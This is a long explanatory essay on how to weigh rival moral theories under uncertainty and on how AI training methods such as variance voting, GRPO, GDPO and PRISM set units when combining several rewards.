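Sceptics hold that comparisons between theories are never, or almost never, possible. Hedden traces the problem to work by the philosophers James Hudson, Edward Gracely and Ted Lockhart between 1989 and 2000. The basic argument is that moral theories do not include a rate for converting their units of value into those of rival theories. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* describes one theory on which only happiness has value and another on which only virtue does. Neither theory includes a rate for trading happiness against virtue, because each gives one of them no value.

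Tarsney, who is not a sceptic, illustrates the difficulty with the case of someone who can kill one person to save others and is divided between utilitarianism and a theory that absolutely forbids killing the innocent. If someone proposed that the killing is right only if it saves at least seven people, it would be hard to see what could make seven the correct number instead of six or twelve.

Gustafsson adds that a universal scale would be irrelevant. National currencies have exchange rates without an underlying international currency, and an agent lacks the exchange rate. Hedden doubts that what a person ought to do depends, in any important sense, on uncertainty about basic moral facts. If total and average utilitarianism are hard to compare, comparing theories that differ more looks hopeless.

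MacAskill and colleagues answer that some comparisons seem obvious. If the philosopher Peter Singer is right about people's duties to the poor, the obligation to give to charity is much stronger than if he is wrong. It also makes sense to say that someone used to think stealing from big corporations was only mildly wrong and now finds it outrageous. A sceptic can reply that such remarks only describe rankings, and that this person used to rank stealing as less serious than lying and now ranks it as more serious. MacAskill and colleagues respond that rankings can't explain why it seems sensible to avoid factory-farmed chicken while believing that eating it is probably fine.

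Hedden gives that response little weight, since he reports having few firm intuitions about what uncertain people should do. The case of humans and animals is harder for a sceptic to dismiss. A sceptic who rejects all comparisons must say that someone who comes to believe that animals matter can't coherently believe that humans matter just as much as before. This is implausible, so the sceptics' argument works against many comparisons but not all.

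Tarsney therefore divides theories into comparability classes, groups within which shared content supports comparisons. An agent could average over the theories within each class and use some other method, such as a best guess, to choose between classes. If some comparisons fail, that is no reason to give up the rest. Someone who can't weigh duty to family against duty to country can still rationally compare the expected returns on two investments.

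### Following the most probable theory

If comparisons are impossible, a simple alternative is to follow the theory with the highest credence, a rule called My Favourite Theory. Gracely supported it, and Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defended it in 2014. The usual objection is that it ignores how much is at stake. Suppose a person has a credence of 0.51 in a theory on which one option is slightly better and 0.49 in a theory on which that option is monstrous. The rule selects that option. Its defenders can reply that "slightly" and "monstrous" have no common measure here, so the objection relies on the comparison in dispute.

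Gustafsson (2022) rejects My Favourite Theory for a different reason, which requires no comparison between theories. An agent has credence 1/2 in each of two theories and will soon read an argument that raises their credence in one of them to 0.6. The agent will then choose between a risky option, worth 5 under the newly favoured theory and 1 under the other, and a safe option worth 4 under both. My Favourite Theory selects the risky option whichever theory the argument favours.

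Now assume the first theory is true. The argument then has a 60% chance of favouring it, so always taking the risk is worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 on average, while always playing safe is worth 4. The calculation is the same if the second theory is true. The rule therefore leads the agent to follow a plan that is worse, under both theories, than always playing safe.

Other methods that avoid comparisons have the same defect. With only two options, range normalisation, variance normalisation and the Borda count also follow the theory with more credence. An agent could avoid this by setting the units once over complete plans, but its later choices would then depend on options it could no longer reach, which Gustafsson finds implausible.

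Any fixed exchange rate avoids the defect, even a badly chosen one. If the agent counts a unit under the second theory as only a tenth of a unit under the first, it will take the risk when the argument favours the first theory and play safe when the argument favours the second. This plan is worth 4.6 under the first theory and only 2.8 under the second, but no other plan is better under both.

Gustafsson still regards exchange rates between theories as arbitrary. But he concedes that maximising expected moral value with a constant exchange rate may be the best approach available, unless rationality requires being certain of one moral theory. This is a good reason to choose some exchange rate and keep to it, though not a reason to choose any particular rate.

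### Hypotheses without reasons

An AI that infers value hypotheses from people's choices may have only a list of utility functions, with no explanation of why anything in them is valuable. Such a list can't fully meet Tarsney's conditions, which require theories to agree about why a good is valuable. In his closest case, a theory simply asserts a double weight, and he hopes for a rough comparison.

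A rough comparison is less useful the more the hypotheses differ. Suppose an AI observes a traveller's bookings and can't tell whether one unit of comfort is worth two or three units of speed to them. If it gives both hypotheses equal credence, a unit of comfort is worth 2.5 units of speed with speed as the anchor and 2.4 with comfort as the anchor. The AI can ignore this difference in nearly every booking. But in Garrabrant's example of humans and chickens, the two anchors gave answers that differed by a factor of about 250,000, which is too wide a range to settle much. The paperclip and staple hypotheses have no values in common, so they have no anchor unless a third hypothesis values both products.

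Designers can sometimes create a shared unit by writing every hypothesis as the same term for human welfare plus different terms for everything else. The AI could then measure all the other values against human welfare. However, this comparison would depend on the designers' judgement that human welfare matters equally under every hypothesis, which the people's choices would not confirm.

The universal scale is even harder to apply. Choices can't distinguish an inferred function from its amplified versions, because they don't reveal the function's unit. MacAskill and colleagues would use moral intuitions and arguments to decide between such versions, but those arguments can't be applied to a function that comes without reasons. A function that only summarises someone's preferences may not be a claim about moral value, in which case it doesn't belong on a scale of moral value.

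## Can the chooser's own preferences supply the unit?

People have preferences about what to do if a hypothesis is true, and they can also have preferences about what to do while they are unsure. The diner's unit k determined the credence q at which the diner would give up the burger, but q also determines k, since k = (1 − q)/q. A diner who would give up the burger at a credence of 25% has a k of 3. On this approach, the uncertain person sets the unit by deciding how to act while unsure, so nobody has to find it inside the theories.

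Some defenders of the approach treat the units as free parameters, to be set by the same moral reasoning that produced the hypotheses and the credences. They argue that any formula for the units determines the credences at which a chooser switches options. For instance, giving two hypotheses equal variance makes the diner switch at 50% when the menu has only two dishes. A diner who would rather switch at 20% can reject the formula.

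Critics reply that people often have several theories and some idea how likely each is, but no idea of their relative scale. The defenders answer that someone with no preference about the units should be content with any of them, and that anyone who is uneasy about a particular choice of units does have a preference. But a person can have no view about the units without being indifferent between them. Someone who can't tell whether eating a burger is a trivial wrong or a grave one may be uneasy about every value of k without having a better one in mind.

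### One set of axioms across all the theories

Riedener (2015) gives the approach an axiomatic basis in *Maximising Expected Value Under Axiological Uncertainty*. An axiology is a theory of which outcomes are morally better than others. In one of Riedener's examples, Red has one pill, which can relieve either a person's mild pain or an animal's much greater pain. Red doesn't know whether animals' welfare matters as much as people's. Riedener asks which act is better given Red's uncertainty, rather than which is better according to the true axiology.

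The theorem assumes that every axiology's ranking of lotteries meets the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and that the ranking in light of uncertainty meets them too. It also assumes, as in Harsanyi's theorem, that the ranking in light of uncertainty never overrides a ranking on which all the axiologies agree. It follows that the ranking in light of uncertainty maximises expected value across the axiologies.

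The units become fixed because each prize in these lotteries pairs an outcome with an axiology, as in "the animal is relieved, and animals count". The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem then gives a single function for all the pairs, with one unit and one zero point. Doubling the numbers for one axiology alone would change how some of the lotteries rank.

Harsanyi's theorem also led to a weighted sum, but only for one set of credences at a time. A diner could satisfy its conditions while using a k of 3 at one credence and a k of 30 at another. Riedener's lotteries can also vary the probabilities of the axiologies, so independence requires each weight to equal the credence times a unit that doesn't change with the credence.

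Some of these lotteries are strange because no act changes which axiology is true, so nobody can choose between relieving an animal when animals certainly count and relieving it when they certainly don't. Others are only unusual, such as one where a demon who knows which axiology is true offers Red a button that helps the animal if animals count and the person if they don't.

But the theorem doesn't fix a value for the unit. A diner with a k of 3 and a diner with a k of 99 both meet all the conditions. Riedener later defended constructivism, the view that comparisons between theories result from an ideal deliberation about what to do given the uncertainty, and don't hold independently of facts about uncertain agents. On this view, if Red's ideal deliberation would switch to the animal at a credence of 25% that animals count, then three times as much is at stake if they count as if they don't,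 and no further fact could make that judgement right or wrong.

This avoids the universal scale and its comparison of value with mass. But the unit then depends entirely on deliberation, and two careful people might reach different units, or no exact unit. Riedener accepts that some plausible axiologies may not be precisely comparable and extends the theorem to cover them.

### Desires under a supposition

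In *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, Makins (2025) starts from what people actually want and separates two obstacles to comparing moral theories. The Reference Problem is that theories may have different conceptions of moral value, so their numbers don't measure the same thing. The Scale Problem remains even when the numbers do measure the same thing. For example, two versions of prioritarianism may agree about what value is and differ only in how much extra weight they give the worse off, but each version's utility function still has an arbitrary unit.

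Makins avoids both problems by replacing the value of an option under a theory with the strength of the agent's desire for it, supposing that the theory is true. If d(A | T) is the desire for option A on the supposition that T is true, and P(T) is the credence in T, the agent maximises

P(T₁) · d(A | T₁) + … + P(Tₙ) · d(A | Tₙ)

In Makins's example, a lottery winner has credence 0.4 in a theory that assigns a value of 1,000 to donating to a malaria charity and 10 to giving the money to close relatives. The winner has credence 0.6 in a theory that assigns them 40 and 60. Weighting these values by credence gives the donation a total of 424 and the family gift 40. But suppose the winner would desire the donation at 70 and the family gift at 50 if the first theory were true, and would have desires matching the second theory's values if that theory were true. The totals are then 52 for the donation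 and 56 for the family gift. The donation would have the higher total only if the winner's desire for it under the first theory exceeded the desire for the family gift by more than 30. On that theory's own scale, the difference is 990.

The method also works for theories without numbers. The Ten Commandments forbid lying but don't assign it a value. A person whose friend sings terribly can still imagine that lying is forbidden and ask how much they would then want to tell the friend the truth.

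Makins considers an objection from the philosopher Richard Bradley. On Bradley's view, a supposition is a standpoint from which someone evaluates options, and options can be compared only from the same standpoint. Makins replies that people make comparisons across standpoints all the time. Bradley's own discussion opens with someone who finds the beach desirable if the day is sunny but not if it is rainy. People also compare beliefs across suppositions, for example by asking whether rain in London given rain in Leeds is more likely than tuberculosis given a positive test.

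The beach example is a good reply, but the comparison with belief is weaker. Probabilities run from 0 to 1 under every supposition, so they come with a shared scale. Desires have no such limits, and Bradley doubts that they share a scale. Makins's proposal requires desire to be a real psychological quantity, as Buchak's psychological realists hold. A formalist can't use it without further preferences to summarise.

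Desires also depend on how much a person cares about morality. Makins regards this as an advantage, because a theory with enormous stakes no longer dominates the decisions of everyone who gives it a little credence, but only of those who would have enormously strong desires if they believed it. Makins adds that a person with weak moral desires may deserve moral criticism but isn't being irrational about means and ends. This distinction is reasonable, but it does little to help someone who already wants to do the right thing and is asking how strongly to want it.

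### Building every hypothesis in one unit

Jennifer Rose Carr proposed in 2020 that uncertain agents should divide their credence between hypotheses about how valuable each option really is, rather than between theories such as utilitarianism and its rivals. These values are *de dicto*, meaning that they are the values assigned by whichever moral theory is correct, and the agent doesn't need to know which one that is. If all the hypotheses use the same unit, the agent can average the values without comparing theories.

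Aboodi (2022), in *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparison*, agrees about the averaging but asks how anyone could be justified in using the same unit. Extani*, a character in the paper, doesn't know whether to follow Peter Singer or the philosopher W. D. Ross on eating fish. He finds a blog post in which Singer recommends maximising the expected value of one function, and an old manuscript in which Ross recommends another. Extani* is now uncertain about functions rather than theories, but he still has no reason to think that 1 on Singer's function equals 1 on Ross's.

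Another character, Inti, does better because her uncertainty comes from her own conflicting intuitions. She first assumes that animal suffering is negligible compared with human concerns. She sets a morally neutral act at 0 and eating the fish at 1, and rates avoiding it at −1. Keeping the same unit, she then assumes that animal suffering matters as much as human suffering. Avoiding the fish is still −1, since going without a meal she craves is just as frustrating, but eating it is now −6. With equal credence in each assumption, avoiding the fish scores −1 and eating it scores −2.5, so she avoids it.

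Inti's numbers also imply when she should switch. Eating is ahead by 2 if animal suffering is negligible and behind by 5 if it isn't, so she should be indifferent when her credence that it matters is 2/7, or about 29%. If she would actually be indifferent only at 40%, the gap of 5 is too large. It should be 3, which changes the value of eating the fish to −4.

Aboodi points out that nothing changes if Inti thinks of her two functions as theories, since she still built them herself and used the same unit for both. Someone whose uncertainty comes from trusting different experts usually can't build the functions this way.

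### Asking for the units

Inti's check suggests a procedure. For n hypotheses, choose one as the reference and ask one question about each of the others, which makes n − 1 questions. Each question concerns two options on which the reference hypothesis i and the other hypothesis j disagree. Suppose that i favours one option by Δᵢ and j favours the other by Δⱼ, each on its own scale. The question is: if one of these two hypotheses had to be true, at what credence in j would you be indifferent? If the answer is q, the weighted differences must balance, so

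aⱼ / aᵢ = (1 − q)Δᵢ / (qΔⱼ)

where aᵢ and aⱼ are the units.

Suppose the diner now has three hypotheses: that only taste matters, that only animal suffering matters, and that only the climate matters. The menu has a beef burger, a chicken wrap and a salad. Beef produces more greenhouse gas than chicken, but a cow provides far more meals than a chicken, so the burger harms fewer animals.

| | Burger | Wrap | Salad | Credence |
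|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taste | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Animals | 0.8 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Climate | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 |

With equal units, the burger scores 0.76, the wrap 0.46 and the salad 0.40. The diner then compares the other two considerations with taste, whose unit is set to 1. Considering only taste and animals, the diner would be indifferent between the wrap and the salad at a 10% credence in animals, so the animal unit is (0.9 × 0.5)/(0.1 × 1) = 4.5. Considering only taste and climate, the diner would be indifferent between the burger and the salad at a 20% credence in climate, so the climate unit is 0.8/0.2 = 4. The effective weights are now 0.6 for taste, 0.9 for animals and 0.8 for climate. The salad scores 1.70, the burger 1.32 and the wrap 0.94, so the diner should order the salad.

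These units predict the answers to other questions. If the only possibilities were that animals matter or that the climate does, the diner should be indifferent between the burger and the wrap at a climate credence of 4.5/8.5, or about 53%. With ten hypotheses, nine questions would set the units, leaving 36 other pairs for checks like this. Another check is to ask about the same pair of hypotheses with different dishes. Between taste and animals, the diner should be indifferent between the burger and the salad at an animal credence of about 53%, because the burger is nearly as good as the salad for animals. A diner who says 10% again is probably reacting to the word "animals" rather than to what is at stake.

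One practical difficulty is that some hypotheses, such as Benthamite and kinship utilitarianism, never disagree, so no question can compare them directly. Each needs its own question against a third hypothesis. Another difficulty is that small errors matter a great deal when the stakes are very unequal. In the original choice between burger and salad, changing the diner's answer from 1% to 2% lowers k from 99 to 49.

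A gamble can move the answer back towards 50%. Suppose the alternative to the salad is a plant-based burger that tastes as good as beef but has a 1% chance of containing meat. If eating meat is wrong, ordering this burger is worse than ordering the salad by only 0.01k. An answer of 50% then implies that k is 100, and 51% implies that k is about 96.

This question mixes uncertainty about facts with uncertainty about values. *Decision under normative uncertainty* distinguishes several versions of expected-value maximisation for such cases. Unless a certain condition holds, these versions recommend different decisions and different attitudes to risk. If the utility functions meet the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the diner gets the same total whether they average over the facts or the hypotheses first. The answer may depend on the version for theories whose values are not utilities in this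 sense.

### When the answers conflict

Suppose the diner answers the question about animals and the climate with 75% instead of 53%. The climate unit should then be a third of the animal unit, which contradicts the earlier answers. Any two of the three answers are enough to fix the units, but different pairs give different units.

| Answers used | Animal unit | Climate unit | Burger | Wrap | Salad |
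|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taste–animals, taste–climate | 4.5 | 4 | 1.32 | 0.94 | 1.70 |
| Taste–animals, animals–climate | 4.5 | 1.5 | 1.32 | 0.54 | 1.20 |
| Taste–climate, animals–climate | 12 | 4 | 2.52 | 0.94 | 3.20 |
| Compromise | 6.2 | 2.9 | 1.60 | 0.76 | 1.82 |

The compromise changes each of the three ratios by the same factor, about 1.39, which is just enough to make them consistent. It selects the salad, but it assumes that all three answers are equally reliable. If only the taste–climate answer was careless, the burger is the right choice.

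It would be better to show the diner the conflict and ask which answer they would change. If the diner stands by all three, we can still rule out the wrap, which scores below the salad in every row, but the choice between burger and salad stays open. When someone's preferences are this unsettled, there may be no fact about the units for further questions to uncover. Leaving the units open has a drawback, though, because Gustafsson's example of the safe and risky options showed that an agent without a constant exchange rate can end up following a plan that is worse under every theory.

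### Is the method circular?

The procedure uses what people say they would do under uncertainty to work out what they should do under uncertainty. This is useful because a few answers settle many decisions. The traveller in the first example answered one question about Bangkok, and that answer settled every gamble over the three cities. Similarly, nine answers about pairs of hypotheses settle what to do with ten hypotheses, whatever the credences and menu. Questions about two hypotheses and two dishes are also easier than the decisions they help with.

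However, the method can't justify the answers. A diner who says they would switch to salad only at 90% has a k of 1/9, so if eating meat is wrong, the wrong matters a ninth as much as a dull lunch. The procedure will recommend the burger until this diner is 90% sure that eating meat is wrong. Under constructivism, the diner might reach a different answer through ideal deliberation, but the axioms alone give them no reason to change their original one.

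The calculation can show what an answer implies. In the choice between saving 30 humans and saving 100 animals, a trustee who would switch to the animals only at an 88% credence that animals count must accept that humans matter a fifth as much if animals count as they do if animals don't. Most trustees would probably rather change their answer, and their reason would come from the value that both views place on human welfare.

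### Whose answers should an AI use?

An AI that learns its hypotheses from data is in much the same position as Extani*. Its utility functions come from outside, and the choices that support them give no information about their relative units, though the AI could still ask someone about those units.

If an AI's preferences come from a mixture, asking the AI about them only recovers the units its designers gave it. An AI that counts a staple as one paperclip will report that it is indifferent between making a paperclip and making a staple when its credence in the staple hypothesis is 50%. An AI that counts a staple as two paperclips will report indifference at a credence of one third. Both answers are internally consistent, and neither is evidence about which unit is better. An AI might do better if it could reason about the hypotheses as Inti does, but then its designers would have to trust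 its moral judgement before they had settled what it values.

Designers can answer questions about the hypotheses they wrote and can express those hypotheses in one unit from the start, but they can't answer in advance for hypotheses the AI forms later. Each new hypothesis requires at least one more question, and the AI must use a default until someone answers it. The designers' answers would also apply to users who might have answered quite differently.

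Users are the natural choice when a decision mainly affects them, such as what to have for lunch. They have less claim to decide how much animals or strangers matter. If an AI pools several users' answers, each user also has a reason to exaggerate. In a choice where the two differences are equal, someone who would really switch at 10% can raise the unit from 9 to 99 by claiming to switch at 1%. Pooling also requires a way to compare one user's units with another's, and their answers don't provide one.

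Even with a single user, the AI may not know k exactly, and averaging over the possible values of k can still favour a different lunch from averaging over the values of 1/k. An AI that treats the user's preferences as the standard then faces the original problem, with possible versions of the user in place of moral theories. But if the user has a settled switching point, it is a fact about the user that the AI can ask for.

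## What units do working AI systems use?

Developers who combine several rewards in one AI system seldom ask anyone for a switching point. The units usually come from how someone happened to write the rewards, or from a normalisation step that makes training run smoothly.

### Trolley problems on a grid

Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, made an early attempt to train agents with credences over moral theories. They began by using the credence-weighted sum of the theories' values as the agent's reward at each step. Ordinary reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward, can maximise this sum without changes. But if one theory's values are in "utils" and another's are in "micro-utils", the second theory's numbers are a million times larger and dominate the sum. Ecoffet and Lehman doubted that utilitarianism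 and deontology, which judges acts by rules, have a common scale. They therefore looked for methods that give each theory influence in proportion to its credence alone.

Their test was a grid version of the trolley problem. A trolley moves one square at a time towards X people. If the agent reaches a switch in time, the trolley turns onto a side track and hits one bystander instead. The utilitarian theory values each outcome at minus the number of people hit. The deontological theory assigns −1 to hitting the bystander, because the agent would have caused it, and 0 to letting the trolley continue. If X is 5 and we weight these numbers by credence and add them without rescaling, the agent turns the trolley whenever its credence in utilitarianism is above 20%.

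Ecoffet and Lehman first tried a method they call Nash voting. Each theory has a simulated voter, and every voter has the same budget to spend for or against any action at any step. The agent weights each vote by the credence in that voter's theory and takes the action with the highest total. Each voter learns to vote so as to get the most value by its own theory. A theory's units don't affect the result, because multiplying all its values by 1,000 changes neither its voter's budget nor the best way for that voter to vote.

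But each voter learned to spend its whole budget on its favourite action, so the theory with more credence won regardless of how many people were on the track. The voters saved part of their budgets only when an episode contained two trolley problems and they couldn't tell how many people the second would involve.

Nash voting also ruled out compromise. In another version of the problem, the side track holds two people, and the agent can instead stop the trolley by pushing a large man in front of it.

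| | Push the man | Turn the trolley | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian value | −1 | −2 | −X |
| Deontological value | −4 | −1 | 0 |

If X is 10, turning the trolley is nearly the best option under both theories, and an equal mixture of these numbers selects it. Nash voting almost never selected it. Instead, it selected the top option of the theory with slightly more than half the credence, and the other theory had no influence. Training was also often unstable.

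Their other method, variance voting, divides each theory's values by their standard deviation across the available actions, using a variance averaged over the situations the agent meets. Each theory's unit stays the same from one episode to the next, so the agent turned the trolley more readily when more people were in danger. It also chose the compromise when the credences were similar.

Variance voting failed when Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action, worth −300 to the utilitarian theory and −10 to the deontological one. The agent never took this action, but in many cases it stopped turning the trolley. For a single choice with X at 5, the agent turns the trolley without doomsday if its credence in utilitarianism is above 50%. Adding doomsday raises the utilitarian standard deviation from 2 to 140 but the deontological one only from 0.5 to 4.5, so the credence has to exceed 89%.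 Option C, which nobody would choose, had the same effect under the range formula. Ecoffet and Lehman note that one could delete doomsday because both theories rank it last, but they saw no obvious way to extend this to harder cases.

The units in variance voting can also fail to converge, because they depend on the situations the agent meets, which depend on how it behaves, which depends on the units. They converged in these experiments, but Ecoffet and Lehman constructed an environment in which they never do.

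### A rescue robot's numbers

Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, also use credences over moral theories but assume the theories' values. In their example, a small firefighting robot is in a burning hospital during a military blockade. One room contains scarce insulin that dozens of patients may need, and another contains an unconscious patient. The robot can deal with only one of the fires. Utilitarianism assigns 1 to saving the insulin and 0 to saving the patient. A deontological rule about people in immediate danger assigns 0 to saving the insulin and 3 to saving the patient.

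The starting credences are 0.6 for utilitarianism and 0.4 for deontology. Szabo and Modgil argue that the robot lacks the computing power to predict how long the blockade will last, so it should trust utilitarianism less when judging the insulin room. They lower the credence in utilitarianism to 0.2 for that room only. The insulin then scores 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 and the patient 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, so the robot saves the patient.

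The paper is about adjusting the credences, but in this case the patient wins because the rule gives the patient a value of 3. With the original credences, the patient would still win by 1.2 to 0.6. If the rule gave the patient 1 instead, the original credences would favour the insulin and the adjusted ones would favour the patient. If it gave the patient less than 0.5, the insulin would win with either set of credences. Szabo and Modgil leave aside how to assign these values.

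Szabo and Modgil mainly show that such adjustments can make the robot choose an option that every theory ranks lower. In their example, one version of utilitarianism values the insulin at 1 and the patient at 0, and another values them at 4 and 3. The adjusted credences in the two versions are 0.6 and 0.4 for the insulin room, but 0.13 and 0.87 for the patient's room. The insulin scores 2.2 and the patient 2.61, so the robot saves the patient, although both versions rank the insulin higher. Szabo and Modgil compare this result to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group reverses when the groups are combined, and argue that the result is not a problem.

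But the reversal depends on an arbitrary zero point. If we subtract 3 from both of the second theory's values, the insulin scores 1 and the patient 0. The 3 doesn't cancel when we compare the options, because the credences differ between the rooms. This dependence is a good reason to doubt that the robot has learned anything from its context that should override two theories that agree.

### Adding rewards for language models

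Developers add reward functions most often when training language and image models. The rewards stand for goals that a model should pursue together, such as giving correct answers and keeping them short. These rewards are not rival hypotheses about one goal, and they have no credences. Experiments with them show how units affect a sum, but can't show which unit is correct for an agent that is unsure about its values.

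Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training method, scores several of the model's responses to the same prompt. It subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. The result is the response's advantage, which sets how strongly training makes that response more or less likely. When there are several rewards, developers usually add them and then normalise the total.

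Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) showed in *GDPO* that normalizing the total reward across responses loses information. Suppose a model writes two responses, and each can earn two rewards of 0 or 1. If the totals are 0 and 1, the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. The advantages are the same if the totals are 0 and 2, so a response that earns both rewards is reinforced no more strongly than one that earns a single reward.

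Their alternative, GDPO, has three steps:

1. Normalise each reward separately within the group of responses.
2. Multiply the results by any chosen weights and add them.
3. Normalise the totals across all the prompts in the batch, so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger.

Before the third step, totals of 0 and 1 still give −0.71 and 0.71, but totals of 0 and 2 now give −1.41 and 1.41.

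Normalising each reward separately also changes how the rewards trade off. In one of Liu and colleagues' tasks, a model learning to call software tools receives a reward from −3 to 3 for correctness and a reward of 0 or 1 for using the right format. The table shows four possible responses to one prompt.

| Response | Correctness | Format | Sum of raw rewards | Sum after separate normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
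| Correct, right format | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1.73 |
| Correct, wrong format | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Incorrect, right format | −3 | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| Incorrect, wrong format | −3 | 0 | −3 | −1.73 |

In the raw sum, correctness matters six times as much as format. Normalising them separately makes them matter equally, so a correct answer in the wrong format ties with a wrong answer in the right format. Developers who want correctness to matter more then have to give it a larger weight.

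The exchange rate also varies from prompt to prompt. If the correctness scores were 3 and 2.9 instead of 3 and −3, the last column would be the same, so a difference of 0.1 on one prompt can count as much as a difference of 6 on another. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues, 2026) gives the general formula. If a reward has weight w and standard deviation σ, normalising it separately gives it an effective weight of w/σ. In GDPO, σ differs for each prompt.

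The rate also changes as the model improves. In Liu and colleagues' mathematics task, the model writes 16 responses to each problem and gets a length reward of 1 for each that stays within 4,000 tokens (word fragments). If half the responses are too long, the standard deviation is 0.52, and the difference between passing and failing is 1.9 after normalisation. If only one is too long, the standard deviation is 0.25 and the difference is 4, so each violation counts about twice as much.

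### What GDPO gained

Liu and colleagues compared the two methods on tool use, mathematics and programming. The table gives results for two models with 1.5 billion parameters, one trained to use tools and the other to solve mathematics problems. AIME is a difficult mathematics competition.

| | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use: accuracy | 17.9% | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| Tool use: correct format | 4.7% | 76.3% | 80.7% |
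| AIME: accuracy | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| AIME: responses over the length limit | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |

GDPO did better on both goals in each task. On AIME, it kept nearly all of the accuracy that GRPO lost while shortening the answers. But for a model with 7 billion parameters, GRPO was slightly more accurate on two of the five mathematics tests, though GDPO kept more answers within the limit on all five.

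A method that improves both goals is better whatever the exchange rate between them. The improvement is therefore not evidence for GDPO's exchange rate, since it could come from the extra information in the training signal.

Liu and colleagues also found that changing the weights often did little. Lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME answers by at most 1.3 percentage points. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly increased it. Short answers are much easier to learn than correct ones, so the model learned to be brief first whatever the weights were. Giving the length reward only when the answer was correct worked better. For the 7-billion-parameter model trained with GDPO, this raised AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, but it also raised the share of overlong answers from 0.2% to 12.3%.

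### Rewards with a larger spread

In *Arena-T2I Hard*, Ban, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained image generators on two rewards: faithfulness, the share of a prompt's requirements that an image meets, and PickScore, a model's prediction of which images people like. They explain that when one reward varies much more than another, it dominates the standard deviation of the sum, which makes the weights very hard to tune, so they used GDPO. On one image generator, training on PickScore alone lowered faithfulness by 1.1%, and training on faithfulness alone lowered PickScore by 2.5%. Training on both with GDPO raised faithfulness by 10.5% and PickScore by 3.5%.

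*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one of three rewards supplies 91% of the variance that GRPO divides by. This divisor is the same for every response to a prompt, so it affects how much the prompt counts in training but not how the rewards trade off within that prompt. Hu and colleagues replaced it with a divisor based on the correlations between rewards and left the rewards' relative weights unchanged. Across four model sizes, their average score on programming tests was 0.8 to 4.2 points higher than GRPO's. GDPO, which does change the relative weights, scored within 0.2 points of GRPO at three sizes and 1.6 points higher at the largest. A new normalisation may therefore improve results for reasons unrelated to the rewards' units.

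Correlated rewards cause another problem, because adding them counts whatever they share more than once. Olaleye and colleagues tried to correct this by converting the rewards into uncorrelated components before adding them. But when two rewards are nearly identical, the conversion magnifies the small difference between them. If their weights are 1 and 0.3, the second reward's effective weight becomes negative once the correlation exceeds 0.55.

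This happened in a mathematics task where the rewards for accuracy and format had a correlation of about 0.98. The effective weights became 2.94 for accuracy and −2.01 for format, so training favoured correct answers in the wrong format over correct answers in the right one. The average format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13. In tool use with three rewards, the correction raised the training reward by 3.8% compared with GDPO, but accuracy on new problems was slightly lower.

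Some developers normalise each reward separately and then weight them all equally. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) did this with three rewards in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, setting every weight to 1. This treats one standard deviation of general appeal as equal in importance to one standard deviation of faithfulness to the prompt. The image generator they trained, a version of FLUX.2-dev, gained 69 rating points on a public leaderboard where people vote between pairs of images. The training also included other changes, such as cancelling the appeal reward for images that exploited its flaws, so the gain does not show that equal weights were the best choice.

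### Mixing policies instead of rewards

*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) argues against adding rewards at all, because rewards differ in scale and adding them makes conflicting goals compete in every training update. Its method, PRISM, trains one language model to work in several modes, one for each reward and one that imitates responses that fail on any of them. To choose each token, PRISM takes a weighted sum of the reward modes' scores for each candidate, then subtracts a multiple of the failure mode's score. Users can change the weights without retraining the model.

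On two sets of science questions, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 62.7 overall when trained with PRISM, compared with 45.0 with GDPO and 41.4 with GRPO. Much of this gain came from following the required format. On the harder set, the model followed the format in 81% of its answers with PRISM and 26% with GDPO, while its accuracy was 33% and 28%, respectively. For a 3-billion-parameter model, PRISM's overall lead over the best alternative was only 0.6 points.

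PRISM still needs units, even though its weights can be adjusted later. In the derivation, each reward mode multiplies a response's probability by e^(ηR), where R is the reward and η is a constant, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. If η is 1 and one response's reward is 1 higher than another's, its odds relative to the other are multiplied by about 2.7. Writing the same reward with numbers twice as large raises that factor to about 7.4. In practice, PRISM trains each mode on rewards divided by their standard deviation within the group, so its unit, like GDPO's, is that standard deviation.

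### Weight vectors of length 1

Research on learning rewards from people's choices is closer to the original problem, because its candidate reward functions are rival hypotheses about what someone wants. A common model describes each option by a list of features and defines the reward as a weighted sum of those features. Since preferences don't fix the overall size of the weights, researchers often restrict the norm of the weight vector.

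That restriction sets a unit. Suppose a delivery robot assigns equal probability to its user caring only about speed, with weights (1, 0), and caring equally about speed and quietness, with weights (1, 1). The trade-off between speed and quietness after averaging depends on how "length" is defined.

| Rule | Speed only | Speed and quietness | Average | Speed : quietness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights add up to 1 | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.75, 0.25) | 3 : 1 |
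| Euclidean length is 1 | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) | (0.85, 0.35) | 2.4 : 1 |
| Largest weight is 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 0.5) | 2 : 1 |

Euclidean length is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. If the robot can gain either 10 units of speed or 27 units of quietness, it chooses speed under the first rule and quietness under the other two.

Euclidean length also depends on the units of the features. If the robot records quietness in units a tenth as large, the user who cares about both has weights of (1, 0.1). Setting the length to 1 and averaging then gives a trade-off of 2 : 1 in the original units. With units ten times as large, the trade-off is about 11 : 1. The user's possible preferences are the same in every case.

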